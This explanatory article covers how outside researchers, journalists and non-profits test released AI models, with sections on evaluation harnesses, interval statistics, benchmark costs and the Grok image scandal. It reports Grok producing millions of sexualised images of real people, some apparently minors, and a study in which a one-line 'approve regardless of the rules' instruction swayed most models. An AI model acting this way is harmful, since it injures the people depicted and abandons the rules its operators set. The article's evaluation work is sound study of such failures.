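# Independent evaluation of released AI models by individuals and small teams

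## Who evaluates released AI models from outside, and what counts as independent?

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or how it behaves. Companies that build large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them before and after release. Outside testers include university researchers, journalists, campaigners, hobbyists and staff at small non-profits. Most of them use the same apps, websites or paid APIs as any other customer, and publish their findings in papers, news stories and leaderboards.

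Researchers usually classify evaluations by who does them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, describes a spectrum of independence. The developer's own staff do first-party evaluation, contractors hired by the developer do second-party evaluation, and people independent of the developer do third-party evaluation. In the strict sense, third-party evaluators had no hand in building the model, take no direction from its developer, and decide for themselves what to test and publish.

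Companies use "third party" more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies the term to experts the company invites. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, goes further and includes specialists who design tests for a developer's internal use, which is second-party work on the stricter scale. According to Stanford HAI's workshop summary, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI divided the company's outside testing into three kinds, namely testing by a recruited network of people who attack its models to find faults, assessments by specialist partners such as government institutes, and research that the company funds or joins. A tester with an ordinary account and no tie to the company fits none of these. When a company reports "third-party testing", it may therefore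 have picked the testers, the subject and the dates.

Before release, only people the developer admits can test a model, and the developer decides how long they have. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. After release, anyone can test the model for as long as they can pay for it. They can no longer delay the launch, but they can test the product as customers use it, including in ways its developer may not have foreseen. Longpre and colleagues criticize policy debate for focusing on pre-release testing by staff and contractors and neglecting independent evaluation.

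### One small test, from start to finish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, two researchers might test whether a model can rerun the code behind published scientific papers and reproduce the papers' numbers. They would collect 100 papers, write down the figures that a correct rerun of each must produce, and decide in advance that an attempt counts only if every figure matches.

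The researchers reach the model through its API, the paid interface through which their program sends text and receives the model's answer. Because the model only produces text, it can't rerun anything by itself. The researchers therefore write a second piece of software, called the harness or scaffold, that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output to the model, keeps a record of the steps so far, and repeats this until the model gives a final answer. A model that acts through tools over many steps is an agent, and one complete attempt by the agent at one paper is a rollout. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, uses "trial" for a single attempt, and other writers prefer "run".

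If the agent succeeds on 60 of the 100 papers, the 60% score reflects the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a harness that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. The same post cites CORE-Bench, a real benchmark about reproducing published research, where switching to the Claude Code harness changed both the score and the cost. Testers' efforts to get the best performance from a model are known as elicitation. OpenAI sells models and has an interest in seeing them tested at full strength, but the government institutes, which sell none, also warn that poor elicitation can lead testers to badly misjudge what a model can do.

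Chance enters as well. Another 100 papers, or another attempt at the same ones, might have given 55 successes or 66. Researchers express this with a 95% interval. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the simplest version is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which here gives 0.60 ± 0.096, or about 50% to 70%. The "95%" describes the method: if the researchers drew many fresh samples of papers and worked out an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true success rate. A rival model that scored 65 might well be no better. And the interval allows only for the luck of the draw. A marking rule that rejects correct answers would leave it exactly as narrow as before.

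### What stands behind a model's name

The two researchers label their results with a model's name, but they tested a deployed model, meaning the model together with everything the company adds to it. Its core is the weights, the very large set of numbers fixed by training. The company may put hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before a customer's message to cover tone, forbidden subjects and the like. Separate programs filter the input and output. The product may also give the model tools, such as web search or a place to run code.

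One name can also refer to several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. A tester who types the same question twice into such a product cannot assume that the same model answered both times.

Settings add to the difficulty because they can change a score even when no new model has been released, as NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the plan of a group that compares biological tests of AI, points out. Its example is reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The "high" and "max" settings can give different scores, and testers do not always report which they used. Outside suppliers who host a model may also run it in a degraded form, for instance with its numbers rounded to save memory. The government institutes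 advise comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

A model's name alone identifies very little. Claude, Anthropic's model, comes in several families, versions and modes, and customers reach it through a website, an API or other firms' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, channel and user's location to fix a fault. Most of the reporting forms the researchers examined collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

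In practice, filters could make the two researchers' benchmark understate what a model can do. If 15 of their papers concern viruses and a filter blocks the work, the benchmark records 15 failures, even though the model might have completed all 15 without the filter. According to NTI, a test of safeguards is evidence about those controls in the configuration tested, and doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability they restrain. Customers have only black-box access, meaning they see only what goes in and what comes out, so they often cannot tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

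### The people who do it

The smallest evaluator is one person with a private set of questions. SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions about everyday situations, comes from the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who keeps most of the questions unpublished because questions that circulate online can end up in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory, a problem researchers call contamination. However, keeping the questions private also prevents readers from inspecting them.

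University groups tend to publish their methods along with their results. Researchers at Princeton, for example, study the reliability of agents. They shared their findings with the American standards agency, which was drafting guidance on benchmarks, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

Newsrooms and campaign groups generally start from a harm that readers would recognise. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts in the names of invented 13-year-olds, asked about self-harm, dieting and drugs, and published the answers. Such tests can show that a product gives a dangerous answer to a child, but not how often real children receive one, because that depends on what they ask.

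Some outside evaluators are non-profits with paid research staff, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce and Palisade Research. METR measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that has pushed for laws on outside verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

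METR also shows why these labels fit studies better than organisations, since no single answer about its independence covers all its work. It evaluates models on its own initiative and also works with developers on unreleased models. It says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, and that it controls its own methods. It has also disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

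### Three things called independence

"Independent" can mean that evaluators are free to choose their method, that they are free to publish the result, or that they have the means to run the test again. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) combine the first two, requiring that evaluators judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. They also require the ability to carry out and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep assessing over time.

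The freedom to design tests is worth distinguishing from the freedom to publish results, because a contractor may design every test and still need the client's consent to publish anything. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports tension of this kind over the evaluation practice that Anthropic set up with the consulting firm Accenture, an early attempt to place evaluators inside a developer.

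A group can make a large intellectual contribution to a test without having the means to repeat it. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and earned credit as co-authors. Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan institute ran a model itself, and the record does not show whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone.

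They also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that control over a test's design, without control over the computing, money and model access behind it, never produced more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their measure of independence, which includes the capacity to keep a programme going and to test adversarially without risking one's access. A team that relies on someone else's equipment can hardly meet that standard in full. More usefully, they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it runs, but free credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can take them back.

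The two researchers with their 100 papers are independent in only some respects. They choose their own method and nobody vets their article, but they can repeat the test only while the company keeps that version of the model on sale and leaves their account open, and only if they can pay for another 100 rollouts. How much this matters depends on what they claim. A full record of one harmful answer can still serve as evidence after the model is withdrawn, but showing that the model got worse between March and June requires running the same test twice.

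### The case for outsiders, and the developers' doubts

The most common argument for outside testing is that companies should not assess their own products. At a workshop summarised by Stanford HAI, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Outside testers have no stake in selling the model, but they may have other interests. A campaign group may hope for an alarming result, and a YouTube channel needs viewers. Because these interests differ from the developer's and from one another, a fault that several such testers find separately is harder to attribute to bias.

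Outside evaluators can also bring wider expertise, since no company employs people from every trade, language and country in which customers use its product. Longpre and colleagues point to an outside audit of how LinkedIn ranks job candidates, which looked for gender and racial bias and produced findings that complemented the company's own tests. LinkedIn's system is a ranking tool, not a general-purpose model, so the case supports the point by analogy. Longpre and colleagues also note that outside researchers can respond quickly when a problem appears in use. Arguments like these have reached policymakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators, which are promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Researchers had already asked for these in a 2024 open letter.

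Developers and biosecurity specialists worry about misuse, because a criminal could also use the methods that testers find for bypassing a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues, who favour outside testing, concede that people post such methods on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. NTI forbids its participants to share exact prompts or ways of bypassing safeguards.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection to inside access than to testing from a customer's account. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, with training data and weights protected, and a customer sees neither. But this protection is imperfect. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the Stanford workshop about attacks that cause a model to output personal information from its training data, and others that steal parts of a model already in commercial use.

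The Forum says that outside evaluators' methods vary in rigour, that few people combine skill in testing AI with knowledge of a field such as biology, and that results are hard to compare without technical standards. Ahmad added that there is no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, or on what subjects. The complaint is fair, but it applies to developers too. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall", and the reports that companies publish with a new model can give little detail about how they got their results.

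## What can a small team establish with public access alone?

With an ordinary account, a small team can support four kinds of claim about a deployed model. The team can show that the model did something at least once. With more work, it can measure how often the model does so over a stated set of prompts, or show that changing one feature of a prompt changes the answer. If the system publishes its output, the team can also count what the system has produced for other users.

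### One documented case

When a company says its product never does something, a single counterexample disproves the claim. The tester needs a record that convinces others the case happened, with the exact prompt, the answer, the date and the product version, but doesn't need statistics.

In January 2026, the social network X said that only paying users could edit images with Grok, the chatbot from X's owner, Elon Musk's xAI. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and digitally undress the people in them. One successful edit from a free account refutes the company's statement, however rare such edits were. Journalists can test a safeguard in the same way. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that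 Grok still sexualised people after being told those people had not consented.

A single case has much less force against a weaker statement. X also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, which describes a policy, so no image can refute it. Nor would one bad example refute a promise to make harmful output rare. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, reported that Grok had made Nazi and ISIS propaganda. This showed that the safeguards had let some through, but not how much.

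Existence proofs also can't show that a behavior is absent. A tester who sends 50 prompts and gets 50 acceptable answers hasn't shown that the model never gives a bad one, because someone else's wording might produce one.

### A rate over a stated set of prompts

A benchmark score, such as the 60% that the two imaginary researchers got from their 100 papers, is a rate of this kind. It is weak evidence about customers' requests unless the papers resemble those requests.

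A measured rate can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), Chun and Elkins, two researchers at Kenyon College in Ohio, had eight models decide loan applications, emergency triage cases and university grade appeals under written rules. In one part of the study, they altered a decisive fact so that the correct decision changed, and the models gave the new correct decision in 82.2% of 1,946 answers. The models were right 97% to 100% of the time in the lending and medical cases, but only about half the time in two grade appeals that depended on whether a student's documents were good enough. Without those two appeals, the overall rate would have been close to perfect, and with more cases like them it would have been far lower. The 82.2% is correct for this mix of cases, so a reader who wants to use it elsewhere has to know what the mix was.

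### Changing one feature of the prompt

Chun and Elkins altered those facts only as a check. They mainly wanted to know whether an emotional appeal sways a model that is supposed to follow rules. Such appeals sway people, and the paper cites a review of 48 studies in which jurors let inadmissible evidence influence them after a judge told them to disregard it.

In a controlled comparison, the tester sends a model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and attributes any consistent difference in the answers to it. One study used this method to test how hardship stories affect models' decisions on applications. In one scenario, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680. The emotional version adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger. The neutral version has a passage on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical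 garden, in the same place. The two passages match in length to within 10%, since a longer prompt might itself affect the answer. Neither passage changes the credit score, so the model should refuse both times. If the study had only counted approvals of the emotional version, it couldn't have shown whether the story caused them. In a third version the score is 700 and the model should approve, which would expose a model that simply refuses everyone.

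The researchers wrote nine scenarios, three in each field. They varied the stories' emotional intensity over three levels and their style between polished and fragmentary, and ran each version 20 times on every model. Of 17,280 calls, 16,564 returned a valid answer. The main result is the difference between two approval rates,

Δ = *p*(emotional) − *p*(neutral),

which came to −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. In other words, the stories made no detectable difference.

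The paper's headline is that the models were about 100 times steadier than people. It compares them using Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

The models' effect size (Cohen's *h*) was 0.003, against 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people. An *h* of 0.3 would raise an approval rate from 34% to about 49%. No people took this test, and the human figures come from published experiments on other tasks. The researchers also did not ask human readers whether their stories were moving. The comparison between prompts is therefore much stronger evidence than the comparison with people.

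Chun and Elkins also tested whether their result held under other conditions. The models may have been ignoring the stories only because they were instructed to, so the researchers removed that instruction. The difference was still only +1.0 points. In a harder test, they deleted the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case, and the difference rose to +2.4 points (interval −1.1 to +5.8). Chun and Elkins treat this as negligible because it is below the 3-point tolerance they had set. But the interval reaches almost twice that tolerance, so the data do not rule out an effect that a lender would care about.

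A one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules did influence the models, raising the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected. The paper's counts contain a mismatch that anyone repeating the study would have to resolve. One table assigns all 16,564 answers to the emotional and neutral versions, while another assigns 14,618 to them and the other 1,946 to the altered-fact check. This is unlikely to change the main result, because the difference between the emotional and neutral versions is so close to zero.

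Collecting the 16,564 answers cost $5.35 in API fees and took about nine hours on an ordinary computer. Repeating every experiment in the paper would cost about $65. These figures exclude the researchers' time, but they show that a careful comparison can cost little enough for almost anyone to afford.

### What five dollars leaves untested

The price was low partly because the models were cheap. GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which the paper classes as frontier models, are inexpensive models from companies that also sell stronger ones. The others were DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and two Llama models. The main experiment included none of the most capable models on sale, and its result may not hold for them, because they might follow the rules more strictly or read more into an applicant's story.

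The prompts were also short. Based on the paper's totals, each call averaged about 570 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the answer. The study used one message per applicant, so it can't show what happens when someone pleads with a model over 30 messages, when a long case file mixes the story with real evidence, or when an agent can look up the applicant's records. Chun and Elkins answer that lenders and triage desks mostly process cases one at a time from structured forms. That is a reasonable defence for a system that reads forms, but it doesn't cover an assistant that talks to applicants.

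A large number of calls can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Running a prompt 20 times gives a better picture of how a model handles that prompt, but no information about a tenth scenario. Adding five immigration scenarios revealed a small but detectable shift of +0.8 points overall, and +6.1 points for the smaller Llama model. In a grade appeal where the rules called for judgement about "substantial progress", the shift was +8.2 points, but the interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so this result is only a reason to look further. The safest reading is that emotional stories rarely change these eight models' decisions when the rules are clear and the case is short.

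### Counting what Grok posted

Companies seldom share their records of what customers ask their models for. Grok was an exception because it has a public account on X. When users asked the account to alter a photograph, it posted the result publicly.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), used totals for Grok's account from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date.

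Several outsiders then tried to measure how many of the images were sexual. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted the account's output over 24 hours. A one-day count is not a safe basis for a monthly estimate, because output can grow fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. The other teams covered longer periods and labelled samples of the images.

| Count by | Dates of images | Images labelled | What counted | Share |
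|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | over 20,000 | people in "minimal attire" | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | sexualised imagery of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | sexualised imagery of men, women or children | 65% |

The teams agree that sexualised or scantily dressed people made up a large part of what Grok posted. This finding is hard to dispute because they worked separately and used different samples. However, their percentages measure different things.

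Even a count of public posts depends on the platform, which can cut off access to the data. X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images there, according to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*.

### How firm is the figure of three million?

The most widely quoted number came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT with invented teenagers. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its calculation. The group classed 12,995 of its 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised and applied that share to all the images Grok had posted in the period, about 4.6 million:

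12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

By the formula for a 95% interval, chance leaves an uncertainty in the share of

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0066,

or about two-thirds of a percentage point. Applied to 4.62 million images, that is roughly 30,000 either way. If chance were the only source of error, the true total would very probably lie between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

The definition of a sexualized image affects the total far more than sampling error does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the campaign group's rule, which covered sexual positions and sexual fluids but also anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". A picture of an adult in an ordinary swimsuit therefore counted. The *Times* reached 1.8 million with a deliberately cautious count that covered only women. The gap of 1.2 million is 40 times the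 sampling error, and the dates explain little of it, because the campaign group's longer period added only about 200,000 images of any kind. The gap doesn't make either total wrong, but a reader has to know what each one counts.

Labelling adds its own uncertainty. The campaign group used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the images, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the model had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model flags. It doesn't show whether false alarms and misses cancel out. If all the errors were false alarms, the true total would be near 2.7 million, and if all were misses, near 3.3 million. Either difference would be ten times the sampling error. The *Times* also used AI, with one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual,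 and its reporters checked a selection by hand.

The estimate for children rests on much less data. The campaign group found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled them up to 23,338. Chance alone makes that total uncertain by about 4,500 either way, almost a fifth. According to Red Hot Cyber, the group's staff checked all of these images by hand. That would remove adults the model had mistaken for children, but it wouldn't find children the model had missed. A spokesperson later told the local news site SW Londoner (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*) that the whole estimate came from a "manually reviewed" sample, which doesn't fit the account of AI labelling.

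AI Forensics' figure of 2% for minors covers everyone in the images who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing, so it measures something different from the lower estimate. Google's Gemini model judged their ages.

Others tend to repeat these estimates with more certainty than the evidence supports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. But the campaign group had given a central estimate, so the true number was about as likely to be lower as higher. Its definition also included swimwear, which the law may not treat as abuse material. heise online's *Analyses* describes the 1.8 to 3 million images as deepfakes, which suggests altered pictures of real people. But the campaign group didn't look at the users' prompts, as Engadget points out, so it couldn't distinguish altered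 photographs from images of people Grok had invented. It also couldn't tell how many of the people pictured had consented.

### What X and the regulators did

The companies' first reactions were dismissive. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reports that X answered a Reuters inquiry by calling the criticism media lies, while Musk replied to public figures' concerns with laughing emojis. Fatimah's (2026) *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* reports that a post from the Grok account admitted to "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot writes that account's posts, so this is weak evidence of what xAI's staff had found. Neither X nor xAI answered the *Times* when it asked about the totals.

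On 8 January, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, and about a week later it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, reports a repeat count in which the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Repeating a count is useful even when people dispute the definition, because a definition that is too broad in both periods can't easily explain a fall of that size. It doesn't identify the cause, since some users may also have lost interest or been scared off by the publicity. The count also covered only X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still generate full nudity and sexual acts, but outsiders can't count those images because they are generated in private.

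Regulators acted before the largest estimates were published, so those estimates can't have prompted their first steps, though they may have added to the pressure afterwards. On 5 January, the day AI Forensics published its first report, the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom were already demanding explanations from X. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, ten days before the *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published their totals. The Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

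A total count of images also doesn't settle whether X broke the law. Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom has to decide whether X assessed the risks to people in Britain, took appropriate steps to keep illegal images from them, and removed such images quickly once it knew of them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Individual images and internal documents may count for more in Ofcom's decision than an estimate of millions. AI Forensics reported the suspected images of minors it found to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation with a recognised role in flagging illegal content. The counts are more relevant to X's own risk assessments. Vergnolle found that one of these had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

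Ofcom's investigation reached its decision phase in October 2026, and the Commission's was still open in early December. On 2 December, a European ban took effect on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* attributes the ban to the outrage over Grok. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting their users from such tools.

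## How many tests does a finding need, and what do they cost?

The teams that counted Grok's images had so many that chance was the smallest source of error. Teams that test agents pay for every attempt, and many can afford only 50 or 100. With so few attempts, chance alone can produce a gap between two models as large as the one the team hoped to report. Before spending anything, testers can work out how many attempts a finding needs.

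### The margin around one rate

The square root in the formula for a 95% interval is the standard error, SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It measures how far a rate would typically shift from one sample of *n* tasks to the next. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of tasks that a margin *m* requires:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

Uncertainty is greatest when the measured rate is 50%, where a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 385 independent prompts. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 1,540, and a margin of one point requires about 9,600. That many prompts is affordable for one-message questions but too expensive for most agent tests.

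The formula breaks down when a test records no failures. If a chatbot passes all 300 trials of a safety test, the measured failure rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width, as if the true rate were known exactly. A better method is to find the failure rate at which the chatbot would still have a 5% chance of passing every trial. A model that fails at rate *p* passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, and after 50 it could be about 6%. At 1%, a product that receives a million such requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

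More generally, the usual interval is too narrow on small benchmarks. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and 30 or 100 observations may not be enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%, and the interval is least reliable near 0% and 100%.

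Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For a score of 20 out of 20, the usual formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while Wilson's gives a range of 84% to 100%. For 60 out of 100, Wilson's gives 50% to 69%, almost the same as the usual formula, so the two researchers with 100 papers lose little by using the usual one.

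Researchers disagree about when to use the central limit theorem (CLT) formula for error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic, recommends it for evaluations with many questions, while Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands. The disagreement matters to small teams because tests that need expert labels tend to be short. One set of 510 legal contracts, labelled by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million.

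### Telling 60% from 65%

Suppose a second model would truly succeed on 65% of papers like those in the researchers' test, against 60% for the first. Researchers usually count a difference as detected when its 95% interval excludes zero. With 100 papers for each model, they would detect this one only about 11% of the time. The customary target is 80%, and statisticians call this probability the power of the test. To reach it, each model needs

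*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

papers. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two models together need 2,940 attempts to settle a difference of five points.

This calculation gives each model its own set of papers. If both attempt the same ones, a run of unusually hard papers drags down both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired comparison as

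√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*),

where *a* and *b* are the two models' standard errors and *r* is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. At *r* = 0.5 the requirement falls by half, to about 735 papers that both models attempt. (Miller's own example puts the saving at a third, but the numbers in it also give a half.) He expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models, since they tend to find the same questions hard. However, pairing needs a record of each model's result on every question, and most published comparisons give only the averages.

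Comparing more models creates more chances for a false positive. Nine models form 36 pairs, and about two of those pairs would show a "significant" difference even if all nine models were equally good.

### Questions that are not independent

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get most of its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of questions that share a passage:

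SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on the two questions and *s̄* is the average score. A product is positive when the model does better than average on both questions or worse on both. With results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, those 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The increase was 88% for MGSM, which repeats 250 maths questions in several languages, but only about 10% for a reading exam with three or four questions a passage.

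The correction is reliable only with a fair number of passages. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks and found that 95% intervals from both the plain and the clustered formula contained the true value less than 95% of the time. They prefer a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ. A team with nine scenarios and thousands of answers should therefore distrust a narrow interval from either formula.

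Repeated runs raise a similar problem. A score varies partly because the researchers happened to choose these questions, and partly because the model happened to answer them as it did this time. Running each question *K* times averages out only the second kind of variation:

variance of the score = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*.

Here *V* is the variation between questions and *W* is the average variation between attempts at the same question. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, which makes *V* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. One attempt at each of 100 papers then gives a margin of 9.8 percentage points. Eight attempts at each reduce it to 6.3, and no number of repeats could bring it below 5.7. One attempt at each of 800 different papers would reduce it to 3.5. A team that made eight attempts at each of 100 papers but treated them as 800 independent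 results would report the 3.5 by mistake.

Some testers try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model varies its answers. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, it triples the variation between questions, because a question the model would have answered correctly 60% of the time is now always answered correctly, and one it would have answered correctly 40% of the time never is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers can still differ at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider groups customers' requests for processing.

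Repeated runs are worth paying for when testing whether an agent is reliable. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of testing costs linked to the EvalEval Coalition, cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed all eight runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. It must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, and a single run cannot show which tasks are which.

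### What an agent test costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public account of what it costs to test agents. The team ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000. That is about $1.84 a rollout, thousands of times the price of one answer in the $5.35 experiment on emotional appeals. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. Each rollout averages roughly 115,000 because an agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one task.

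At an average of $1.84 each, the 2,940 attempts needed to distinguish 60% from 65% would cost about $5,400, and the paired version about $2,700. But few teams would pay the average price, because cost varies with the model and the harness. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The harness determines how many steps the agent takes and how much text it sends at each step. The Hugging Face survey lists the cheapest and most expensive runs on HAL's benchmarks, four of which appear below. The last column gives the standard error for one run with a 50% score.

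| Benchmark | Tasks in one run | Cost of one run | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 papers | $2 to $510 | ±15 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4 to $1,600 | ±14 points |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 | ±10 points |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 to $1,610 | ±6 points |

CORE-Bench Hard closely resembles the two researchers' imaginary test. At its prices per paper, their unpaired comparison would cost anywhere from $130 to $33,000.

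Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% on ScienceAgentBench at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. The unpaired margin of error on that three-point gap is about 12 points, so the leaderboard scores can't show which model is better at the tasks. The difference in cost is much more certain and may be more useful to a buyer.

According to the Hugging Face survey, a statistically credible version of HAL would have to run everything eight times, which would cost about $320,000, or $40,000 per run. That looks like a poor way to buy precision. In Miller's example, the first four runs achieve three-quarters of the improvement possible from repeats. The next four, which would cost HAL another $160,000, add only an eighth. Adding tasks would be a better use of the money, but no one has written them. Eight runs do make sense for measuring consistency, which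 is the survey's main concern, and HAL has paused its testing of new models to work on reliability.

Some benchmarks cost far more because the agent has to do research. PaperBench requires it to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One evaluation costs about $9,500, including grading by a language model, so running six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. A version that skips running the code costs less than half as much, but it doesn't test whether the replication works.

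### What a bigger sample would have missed

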